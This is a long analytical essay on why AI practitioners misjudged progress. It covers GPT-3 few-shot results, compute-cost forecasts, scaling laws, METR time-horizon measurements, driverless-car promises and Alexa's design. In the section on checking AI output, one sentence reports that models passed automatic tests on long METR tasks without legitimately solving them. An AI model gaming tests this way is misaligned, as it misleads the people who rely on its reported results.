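Brown and colleagues tested that expectation a year later with GPT-3, typically putting between 10 and 100 worked examples of a new task in the prompt. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | GPT-3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% | About half right for the next-largest model |
| Adding or subtracting five-digit numbers | 9–10% | |
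| Word analogies from the SAT, an American college entrance exam | 65.2% | 57% for the average applicant |
| SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests | 71.8 | 69.0 for BERT-Large, an older model tuned for the tests; 89.0 for the best tuned system |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (part of SuperGLUE) | 49.4% | 50% for guessing; 76.1% for the best tuned system |
| Reading questions from high-school English exams | 46.8% | 90.0% for the best tuned system |

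BERT-Large had trained on about 125,000 labelled examples from the SuperGLUE tests. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat BERT-Large's overall score.

When the team searched the training text for 2,000 of its three-digit addition problems, it found only 17, so GPT-3 was not doing the arithmetic mainly from memory. GPT-3 also wrote short news articles that readers could tell from human ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

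Sceptics also had plenty to cite. GPT-3 had trouble with questions like whether cheese will melt in the fridge, and it could almost never restore a word spelled backwards. Its longer texts sometimes contradicted themselves. The developers did not know how much the model learned new tasks from the examples in a prompt and how much it recognised tasks from its training. They also thought that scaling up pure prediction was likely to hit limits and would probably have to be combined with other methods, such as learning from human feedback.

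A product team in 2020 with one task and a good dataset was right to keep its narrow system, which would usually have been more accurate than GPT-3. If the team compared GPT-3 only with its own product, it could reasonably dismiss the model. But GPT-3's ability to take on another task with few examples was more important. For someone forecasting general capabilities, a mediocre score after 32 examples was more surprising than an excellent score after 100,000.

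OpenAI still used labels to turn GPT-3's successors into ChatGPT, paying people to write and rank answers. But this feedback improved the model's answers on many subjects at once, so the company didn't need a new dataset for each new kind of request.

Ng adapted quickly once the faster method worked. In his 2023 talk, he used an OpenAI model and a few lines of code to write a program on stage that judged whether a piece of text was positive. He told the students that many applications that used to take him six months would now take them a day or two. He also saw companies building ten features at once and keeping whichever ones people used, which would have been impractical when each feature required its own dataset.

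### Professors used the same method

If being used to this method explains the late forecasts, it should have affected academics too, because they also trained one system per task. It evidently did. AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of AI, convened the panel that wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). Thirteen of its 17 members worked at universities. The panel found no "general purpose" AI, and said that each application required years of focused research and "a careful, unique construction". Its view matched those of Ng and the National Science and Technology Council. The agreement is not completely independent, since Brooks was on the panel, but he was one of only four members from outside universities.

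AI100's *AI Research Trends (Annotated)* (2021) reprints the panel's list of 11 active research areas, none of which was about training one large model on general text. Under natural language processing, the panel expected research to move towards systems that could hold a dialogue. The academics had noticed that labels were scarce, and they included crowdsourcing partly because paying people online was a way to get large amounts of labelled data quickly.

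The errors of the researchers surveyed in 2016 also fit this explanation. The dates they predicted were too late for essays, code and mathematics, where pretraining removed most of the need for task-by-task labels, and too early for folding laundry. The AI100 panel said deep learning had only begun to influence robotics, largely because large labelled datasets were much harder to get there. The internet also has no record of hand movements comparable to its text. These errors support the explanation only moderately, because we would expect roughly the same pattern under any account in which language models came as a surprise.

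The method explains less about any difference between product builders and academics. In the 2019 survey of conference authors, those in industry did not, on average, predict later dates for HLMI than academics did. Paying for labels could have led practitioners to predict later dates, because they may have felt the cost more than professors who downloaded standard datasets, but the survey doesn't show that pattern.

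Old habits also can't explain everything researchers got wrong. Machine learning conference authors surveyed in 2022 failed to foresee what ChatGPT would do a few months later, even though they could already have read about a model that learned tasks from a few examples and paid OpenAI a small fee to try it.

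## The belief that computing costs would stop progress

In 2019 Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice-president of AI, believed roughly that larger networks would keep learning to do more but that no one was likely to pay for them. His forecast is more useful than most practitioners' remarks because he supported it with numbers that readers can check against later spending.

### Seven figures in 2019

Pesenti raised the problem of computing costs at a conference in July 2019. VentureBeat (2019) reported his view that the field was already reaching "the peak compute companies like Facebook and Google can afford for an experiment". He expected companies to keep using more computing power and benefiting from it, but more slowly, because nobody could sustain tenfold growth every year. He wanted better software to make up the difference. As an example of a cheaper approach, VentureBeat cited the poker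 program Pluribus, which Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University had trained with $150 of cloud computing.

In December he told Wired that the field would soon "hit the wall". Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* quotes his figures from that interview. He said that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold each year, and that one might now cost seven figures, but that the cost would not reach nine or ten figures because "nobody can afford that".

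Pesenti told Wired that deep learning worked best when people scaled it up, and that they could apply it to mathematics and proteins. He also thought it had many limitations and was a long way from human intelligence, but his claim about cost doesn't depend on that. He predicted that the growth in costs would fall below tenfold a year and that no experiment would cost $100 million or more, but he gave no date for either.

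### OpenAI's chart

In July, Pesenti had credited the tenfold figure to OpenAI, where Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published the analysis in 2018 as "AI and Compute". Now titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, it estimates how many arithmetic operations it took to train well-known systems. The number used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image recognizer that trained on two graphics cards in under a week, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. It doubled about every 3.4 months, compared with roughly every two years before 2012. Better chips helped, but most of the growth came because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

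The chart counted operations rather than dollars, and chips get cheaper. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used a trend in which the computing power that a dollar buys grows by about 38% a year. On that trend, tenfold annual growth in computing power would multiply costs by about 7.2 each year (10 / 1.38). Pesenti's version therefore slightly overstated the growth in costs, but even at the corrected rate, an experiment that cost $5 million in 2019 would have grown into one costing almost $14 billion by 2023.

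OpenAI drew a different conclusion from the same chart. It believed that the largest training runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Most neural network computing was also used to run finished models, so companies already had reasons to own far more chips than they used for training. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

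### What a bigger budget buys

A month after the Wired interview, OpenAI researchers published a much better guide to what the money would buy. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a language model's loss changes with the computing power used to train it. The loss is a measure of error, and it is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next. If developers divide the computing power sensibly between a larger model and more text, the loss follows a simple formula:

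*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power and *C*₀ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their data. Every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, because 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. The loss follows a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes.

By itself, the formula makes large budgets look like a terrible deal. Halving the loss takes about a million times (2^20) as much computing power. At constant chip prices, raising an experiment's budget from $5 million to $500 million, a level Pesenti ruled out, would cut the loss by only about 21%.

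Spending more on computing was attractive because the returns were predictable. The trends held over more than a millionfold range, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of deviation at the upper end. A lab could train some small, cheap models, extend the trend, and estimate the loss of a model 100 times as expensive before paying for it. It also did not need a new idea for each increase in scale. Changing the proportions of a network by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. Models that got better at predicting their training text also got better at predicting other kinds of text, by about the same amount.

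The formula does not show how valuable a lower loss is. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic gave some evidence of that a few months later. If modest drops in loss could bring abilities like that, it was reasonable to pay for another step or two of scaling.

It was less reasonable to assume that the line would go on forever. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that it has to flatten before the loss reaches zero. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), builds this into the formula:

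*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* · *C*^−α

More computing power cannot reduce the loss below *L*∞, so each tenfold increase takes a fixed percentage off only the part of the loss above *L*∞. *A* and α are constants fitted to a particular set of experiments, and the slope can differ in others.

Not all of OpenAI's own bets succeeded. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when it came out in February 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Josh You, a data analyst at the research institute Epoch AI, believes OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 broke that pattern.

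But progress continued. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. Even if one way of spending on computing power reaches its limit, developers may find another.

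### From $5 million

Pesenti's "seven figures" could mean from $1 million to just under $10 million. The table starts from $5 million and shows three growth rates. The slower two are estimates of how fast training costs have actually grown. Cottier's team estimated that they grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to 2023 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), and Epoch AI's figure in November 2026 was 3.5.

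| Year | Tenfold a year | 3.5 times a year | 2.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| 2020 | $50 million | $18 million | $12 million |
| 2021 | $500 million | $61 million | $29 million |
| 2022 | $5 billion | $214 million | $69 million |
| 2023 | $50 billion | $750 million | $166 million |

Pesenti was right that the rate could not last, since nobody spent $50 billion on a training run in 2023. Growth in computing power slowed too, averaging about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90% interval is four to six). This fits the newer estimate that costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2.

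Even at the slower rates in the table, costs pass $100 million by 2023. Whether real experiments cost that much depends on what counts as the cost. Training a model uses up only part of the value of the chips, because the company can use them again afterwards. Cottier's team spread the purchase price over the chips' useful life and estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, including energy. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million to train, whether it prices the chips at rental rates or by their loss of value. It warns that the underlying figures rest largely on vague public statements by xAI.

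Final training runs are also a small part of computing costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final runs for models it released. The rest paid for things like trial runs, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

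| What the money paid for | Estimate | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs for all of GPT-3's development, 2020 | $4 million | Seven |
| GPT-4's final training run, published 2023 | $40 million | Eight |
| Hardware costs for all of GPT-4's development | $90 million | Eight |
| Buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 | $800 million | Nine |
| Grok 4's final training run, 2025 | $490 million | Nine |
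| All of OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | $5 billion | Ten |

By any of these measures, Pesenti was proved wrong about nine figures in less than six years. On public evidence, he may still be right about ten figures for a single run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, which put the most expensive run at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's. However, the estimates cover only some models, and the labs rarely disclose what they spend.

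Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, made the opposite mistake in April 2024, when he said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. No public estimate shows that anyone did. In the same month, Meyer (2024) reported in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that some experts forecast that training might soon become too expensive, the same worry Pesenti had raised when costs were much lower.

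### The conference-goers' forecast

Researchers judged the growth rate less accurately than Pesenti did. In the 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences, Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed respondents OpenAI's chart and asked how likely the trend was to continue for five years and for ten. In aggregate, respondents gave it more than a 75% chance of lasting ten years.

If computing power grew tenfold every year, it would increase ten billion times in a decade. Even with chips improving by 38% a year, the cost would rise about 400 million times. If the largest run of 2018 had cost only $100,000, the largest run of 2028 would cost $40 trillion, more than a third of the world's annual output. Carey (2018) was already asking in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, in July 2018, what would follow if experiments kept growing so fast.

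Some respondents may have taken "this trend" to mean rapid exponential growth, however fast, in which case they have been right so far. If they meant the line on the chart, they were far off, because fivefold growth a year multiplies computing power by about ten million in a decade, a thousandth of what the chart implied. A 75% forecast of something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.56, more than twice as bad as the 0.25 for answering 50%.

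Working at a company that had to pay for experiments may have helped Pesenti notice that exponentially rising computing costs would eventually reach the limit of what companies could spend. Many conference-goers either did not notice this or did not calculate the costs. However, Pesenti underestimated how much companies could spend.

### Whose budget?

Product budgeting could plausibly have encouraged the belief that computing costs would stop progress. A manager normally justifies an experiment by what it will add to an existing product. Facebook, for example, used AI to choose adverts and moderate posts for 2.8 billion people. If a model 100 times more expensive would have caught only slightly more hate speech, any sensible manager would have rejected it as unaffordable.

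But that kind of budget reflects what AI can do already. If a larger model makes a new product possible, a company can justify spending more. ChatGPT had this effect after 2022, by bringing in customers and then investors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Tenfold growth would have required the same amount for one experiment in 2023, although OpenAI's figure also covers running its models for customers.

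OpenAI's comparison with the world's hardware spending was a better guide in 2018 than a company's research budget, because it left room for new sources of money. It is less reassuring now that yearly investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, or almost 1% of what the world produces. Epoch AI argues that the leading labs can outgrow the rest of the industry for only a few more years. After that, fourfold yearly growth in their computing power would require total investment to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Even then, Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop, because companies would keep their existing chips and continue to buy better ones. Pesenti's argument about the rate of growth is as good as it was in 2019, but the limit now comes from the size of the world economy.

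One executive's forecast doesn't show that product managers in general thought this way, and companies with products to sell did pay for large models. Google, the other company Pesenti named, spent about $30 million on the final training run for its Gemini Ultra model. Meta, formerly Facebook, owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025 still went to choosing posts and adverts, so its older products gave it a reason to buy chips in bulk. By January 2028, its Hyperion data centre should have more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre.

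## Reliable enough to sell

A company that can afford a large model still has to make it work often enough for customers to pay. Product teams spend a lot of time on failures, and they could conclude that a task is impossible when a system merely gets it wrong too often. Ng's example of the cyclist's hand signal is close to this, because a system that usually recognizes a raised arm is still far too unreliable for safe driving.

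Practitioners at the time rarely spelled out this reasoning, so the evidence that it caused late forecasts is mostly circumstantial. But the inference was tempting because small error rates compound over a long task.

### A hundred steps at 99%

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a system gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the system gets the whole task right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

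| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

A system that gets 95% of steps right will almost always fail a 100-step task. If its error rate falls from 5% to 1%, it will finish more than a third of such tasks, and at 0.1% it will finish about 90%. Someone who looks only at finished tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then a great deal at once.

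Most tasks don't divide neatly into steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version that does without them. The system has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, so its success rate falls the way a radioactive sample decays. Its half-life *h* is the length of task it completes half the time, and the rest follows:

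Success rate on a task of length *t* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Longest task at success rate *p* = *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5

A system that completes one-hour tasks half the time would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 19 minutes, 90% on tasks of 9 minutes and 99% on tasks of 52 seconds. A buyer who insists on 99% and a researcher who is impressed by 50% would disagree by a factor of nearly 70 about how long a task the system can handle.

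Ord also estimated how long reliability takes to improve. If the half-life doubles every seven months, a system takes about a year to go from 50% to 80% reliability on a given task, and about four years to go from 50% to 99%. On these assumptions, a practitioner whose system worked half the time should have expected to wait years, not decades, for a product reliable enough to sell.

### How long a task can models complete?

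The seven-month figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, in which METR gives the same tasks to skilled people and to AI agents. METR records how long the people take, then fits a curve to show how each model's success rate changes with that time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long it runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

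The last column of the table shows what Ord's formula would predict for 80% success.

| Model | METR's estimate from | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if failure were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours | 27 minutes | About 1.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours | A little over 1 hour | About 3.9 hours |
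| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | No reliable figure | 3 hours 6 minutes | |

When METR added Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The earlier 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

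Reliability has also improved faster than forecasters expected. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to predict the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. METR published the Mythos figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

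These are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

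Work inside companies seems to be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research tasks. For the same models, the projected 80% horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the projection was 26.7 hours, which by Naam's ratios corresponds to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the projected horizons are extrapolated from another index and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a similar result at Epoch AI, which gave its own staff's work to six models, including the two that led its capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for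 employees.

### Failures that cluster

Ord's formula roughly fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet but greatly overestimates the 80% horizons of the later models. Ord has since dropped the idea. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's new view that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". An analysis by Gus Hamilton also suggested falling failure rates. In the curve Hamilton fitted, a shape parameter of 1 means a constant failure rate and a lower number means a falling one. The best models came out between 0.6 and 0.9, and people at about 0.37.

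Zhao shows that the curves alone can't answer the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for a model, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of six minutes. The model completes about 47% of one-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would complete 5% of four-hour tasks (0.47^4), but it completes 38%, nearly all of them easy. Its failure rate appears to fall, although it is constant within each task.

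Repeated attempts suggest that tasks differ a lot in how often a model succeeds at them. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. An analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs across METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

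Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also comes from METR's method. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes METR's curve shallower. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. This reduced the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours.

A minute of human time also doesn't always represent the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

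AI failures cluster in certain kinds of task, which makes models easier to sell. A model that failed half its tasks at random would be unreliable for every customer, but if it always succeeds on some kinds of task, a company can find out which ones and sell it for those. A builder who assumes the average failure rate applies to every use will be too pessimistic about the best uses.

A team that tests a model on each step separately can still overestimate how well it will do in a long workflow. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao doubled the number of steps and found that accuracy fell even on the first ones, which were identical in both versions. Much of the drop came from the longer lists the models had to read.

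### When "too unreliable" turns into "impossible"

Suppose a customer will buy an AI system only if it completes a one-hour task 99% of the time. Under Ord's formula, a model with a half-life of 7.5 minutes completes the task 0.4% of the time. After three doublings of the half-life it succeeds half the time, and after three more it succeeds 92% of the time. The customer refuses the model at all three points. A sales team that reported only those refusals could not tell that the model had gone from almost never doing the task to usually doing it.

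The 99% requirement makes sense if nobody will check the result. If someone can, the calculation is different. Say a person takes *d* minutes to do the task and *c* minutes to check an AI's attempt, and does the task from scratch whenever the attempt is bad. The expected time with AI is:

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

This is less than *d* whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*d*. A programmer who can check an hour's worth of code in ten minutes saves time on average if the model succeeds more than 17% of the time. At 50% success, the average falls from 60 minutes to 40. A commenter on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* wrote that a 50% success rate is "genuinely transformative" where a person reviews the output and a disaster where it goes straight to customers.

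For Ng's customer-service email, an employee can check a three-paragraph draft in seconds, so drafts would have helped even if only one in three was usable. A system that answered customers unsupervised would have needed to be very good. Facebook's engineers had good reason to set a high bar for photo descriptions, because a blind user can't look at the picture to see whether the word "boat" is right.

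The formula assumes that the checker catches every mistake, which gets harder as tasks get longer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, human reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic tests had scored as successes on METR tasks of more than eight hours, because the models had not solved the tasks legitimately.

A person who has to be ready to take over from a self-driving car must watch the road for the entire trip, so *c* equals *d*, and the car saves no attention however rarely it makes a mistake. A taxi company still has to pay a driver unless the car is reliable enough to run without one. If a focus on failures made practitioners pessimistic, people building driverless cars should have been the most pessimistic.

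### Four promises about driverless cars

They were among the most optimistic people in the industry.

| Speaker | Date | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's self-driving car project | March 2015 | His team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | The project, renamed Waymo, opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix |
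| Ford | August 2016 | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels or pedals, working in ride-hailing fleets in 2021 | Argo AI, the start-up Ford was funding to develop the technology, closed in 2022 |
| General Motors | November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise missed the date, later ran a service in San Francisco, and suspended it in 2023; GM disbanded Cruise in December 2024 |
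| Elon Musk, head of Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

At the start of 2026, six years after Musk's date, only a few American cities had driverless taxis. Brooks considered Waymo the clear leader, with Amazon's Zoox a very distant second, and did not think Tesla was on the way to a real service. Waymo has been adding cities but still doesn't operate in most of the country. People now rarely discuss the family car that drives itself anywhere, which is what many had in mind in 2015.

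All four speakers ran or spoke for organizations that were building the cars. Urmson had worked on Google's project since 2009 and knew its failures in detail. Their optimism counts against the idea that seeing failures up close makes people pessimistic, or at least shows that other pressures can easily outweigh that effect.

The people who made these promises also ignored how little a good demonstration proves about rare failures. If a car drives *n* miles without a certain kind of accident, we can say with 95% confidence only that the accident happens less than about 3/*n* times per mile. American roads have roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven. Even an impressive test programme of a million miles without a death is compatible with a death rate more than 200 times as high. It would take about 240 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that the car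 was no worse than average.

Rare failures can also happen at the same time. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, by the company's count, but they asked for human confirmation more often than the staff could answer. A company that staffs its human backup as if failures were independent will have too few people when many failures happen at once.

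Brooks was far more cautious about driverless taxis in 2018 than any of the four, and the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast automated truck driving for 2027. Both forecasts look much better than the promises. But Brooks had also built commercial robots, so having shipped products doesn't distinguish the worse forecasters from the better ones.

### Hinton and the radiologists

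Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneering neural network researcher, made one of the best-known forecasts that erred in the same direction. He told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Hospitals did not follow the advice. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American radiology programmes had offered a record 1,208 training positions that year and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that his 2016 remark had been too broad and that he had meant only image analysis.

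Hinton has a better case on image analysis. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women in *The Lancet*. Radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the work of reading the scans by 44%.

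This test had radiologists use AI to read mammograms, so it can't show that AI alone does better than a radiologist, or that the results apply to other scans. It does show that AI can replace a good deal of the reading. The growth in radiology jobs is less surprising given that reading is only part of the work. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI cut that time by 44%, it would save about 16% of their working time, though the two figures come from different settings. A saving of that size would disappear quickly if doctors ordered more scans.

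Hinton had gone directly from a claim about AI capability to a forecast about jobs. Someone who ran a radiology department in 2016 could have pointed out that radiologists also talk to other doctors, supervise scans and take legal responsibility for reports. Knowing this would have improved the jobs forecast, but it would not have helped much in predicting how well a neural network would read a mammogram ten years later.

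### What working on deployment taught people

Practitioners seem to have been too optimistic about products they were building or selling and too pessimistic about capabilities they were not working on. Andrew Ng, who put evil AI centuries away, expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years, and the car builders expected to transform transport within five. This pattern is based on a small number of famous remarks, though, and a few prominent counterexamples could change it.

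Knowledge of deployment was most useful for judging how long a working demonstration would take to reach wide use. Brooks used it that way, and McKinsey's adoption dates, which allowed for costs and integration, have needed much less revision than its dates for capabilities. But the knowledge helped only when people applied it, and the car companies had plenty of it but didn't. It was also less useful when the new product was unlike the old ones. Someone who had spent years getting robots into factories had learned something about driverless taxis, but much less about a chatbot that anyone with a browser could start using the same day.

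Knowing a system's failure rate was least useful for forecasting what a new kind of model could do. A rate measured in 2018 described a system built in 2018, and the team that measured it usually had no particular insight into how fast it would fall. Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar mistake with much better data. In January 2026 she forecast that the best 50% horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would stay below about 15 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by early March she called her forecasts for software much too conservative.

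## Employers, incentives and unpublished results

By 2019 researchers at Amazon were building language models for Alexa, the company's voice assistant, but customers saw almost none of that work. Alexa is an unusually well-documented case of a workplace hindering general models, because Amazon's engineers published papers on the system and former employees have since explained what went wrong. Showing that an employer changed what people believed about the future of AI is much harder, and most such claims are conjecture even where the incentive itself is documented.

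### How Alexa looked for a recipe

Amazon divided Alexa's abilities into domains, such as music and calendars. *Fast and Scalable Expansion of Natural Language Understanding Functionality for Intelligent Agents* (Goyal, Metallinou and Matsoukas, 2018) explains how developers added a domain. They listed the things a user might want, called intents, such as FindRecipeIntent, and gave the intents slots, or blanks for details, such as FoodItem. Then they wrote typical requests, such as "find a recipe for chicken", and listed words that could fill each slot. Software substituted those words into the requests, so "find a recipe for chicken" also produced "find a recipe for pasta".

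When someone spoke, Alexa turned the speech into text, picked an intent, filled its slots and passed the result to a program that carried out the request. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) compares an intent to a function in a computer program and its slots to the function's parameters. If no developer had defined an intent for what the user wanted, wording the request more clearly would not help.

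For Amazon's own domains, teams also had to collect more phrasings and label real requests by hand, which Goyal's team called "an expensive and lengthy process". The best data came from users, but people don't use a domain much until it works. *A Re-ranker Scheme for Integrating Large Scale NLU models* (2018) describes three models for every domain. One decided whether a request belonged there, one chose the intent, and one picked out names and other details. The project used about 10 million labelled requests. *A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach for Large-Scale Domain Classification* (2018) points out that even redrawing the boundary between two domains meant relabelling old data.

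Apple's Siri had much the same design. Chen, Sagar and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Domain Classification in a Commercial Spoken Personal Assistant*, report more than 60 domains and 870,000 training examples just for the component that chose between them. One request it got wrong was "Spell volume", which looks like both a spelling question and a command to change the volume. The Apple team tried to avoid labelling requests that Siri could not handle even in principle, because those requests couldn't improve the component. This was sensible, but it meant that the labelling effort went into Siri's existing abilities.

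Demand for voice features soon exceeded what Amazon's language experts could build, so the company let other developers build their own add-ons, called skills. There were more than 25,000 by November 2017. Amazon isolated each skill so that a bad one could not harm the rest of Alexa, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that this made conversation less natural. Most skills were small. Among about 200 that Goyal's team studied, the median had three intents and 42 example phrases.

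Goyal's team even used a form of pretraining. It trained a network on 4 million labelled requests from established domains and then adapted it to each new domain, which cut the median error rate from 9.2% to 7.9%. The improvement was worthwhile, but the network still needed labels and a new set of outputs for every domain. An engineer who knew pretraining from this project could easily have seen it as a way to save some labelling.

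### Alexa's own language models

Mihail Eric joined Alexa as a research scientist in early 2019, on a team that was supposed to bring new research into the product. He writes in *How Alexa Dropped the Ball on Being the Top Conversational System* (2024) that the team built the organization's first large language models, but that most of its technology "never saw the light of day". He also led work on training large transformers, which he thinks could have produced an Amazon equivalent of ChatGPT well before OpenAI released it.

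Eric blames the organization. Researchers waited weeks for access to data and sometimes had to run experiments on ordinary processors rather than the specialized chips their models needed. His team found that annotators had been mislabelling thousands of examples a day for months because their labelling scheme was wrong. Fixing it would have taken several rounds of approval and would not have helped the responsible manager's case for promotion, so the team gave up. Leaders also expected research to feed into a product, typically within a quarter.

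More than a dozen other former employees gave similar accounts in *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024). A senior data scientist said that in mid-2022, two years after GPT-3 became public, he began trying to convince his directors that generative AI required a new strategy, but failed until ChatGPT came out.

Alexa's division into domain teams caused trouble again when Amazon tried to catch up. Each team wanted to tune the new language model on its own data, but training it for music could make it worse at controlling lights. One scientist called tuning for 12 domains "almost a lottery". The company also had little useful conversation to train on, because customers had learned to talk to Alexa in short commands. Anyone using those records to judge what people wanted from an assistant would have seen mostly requests for timers, music and the weather.

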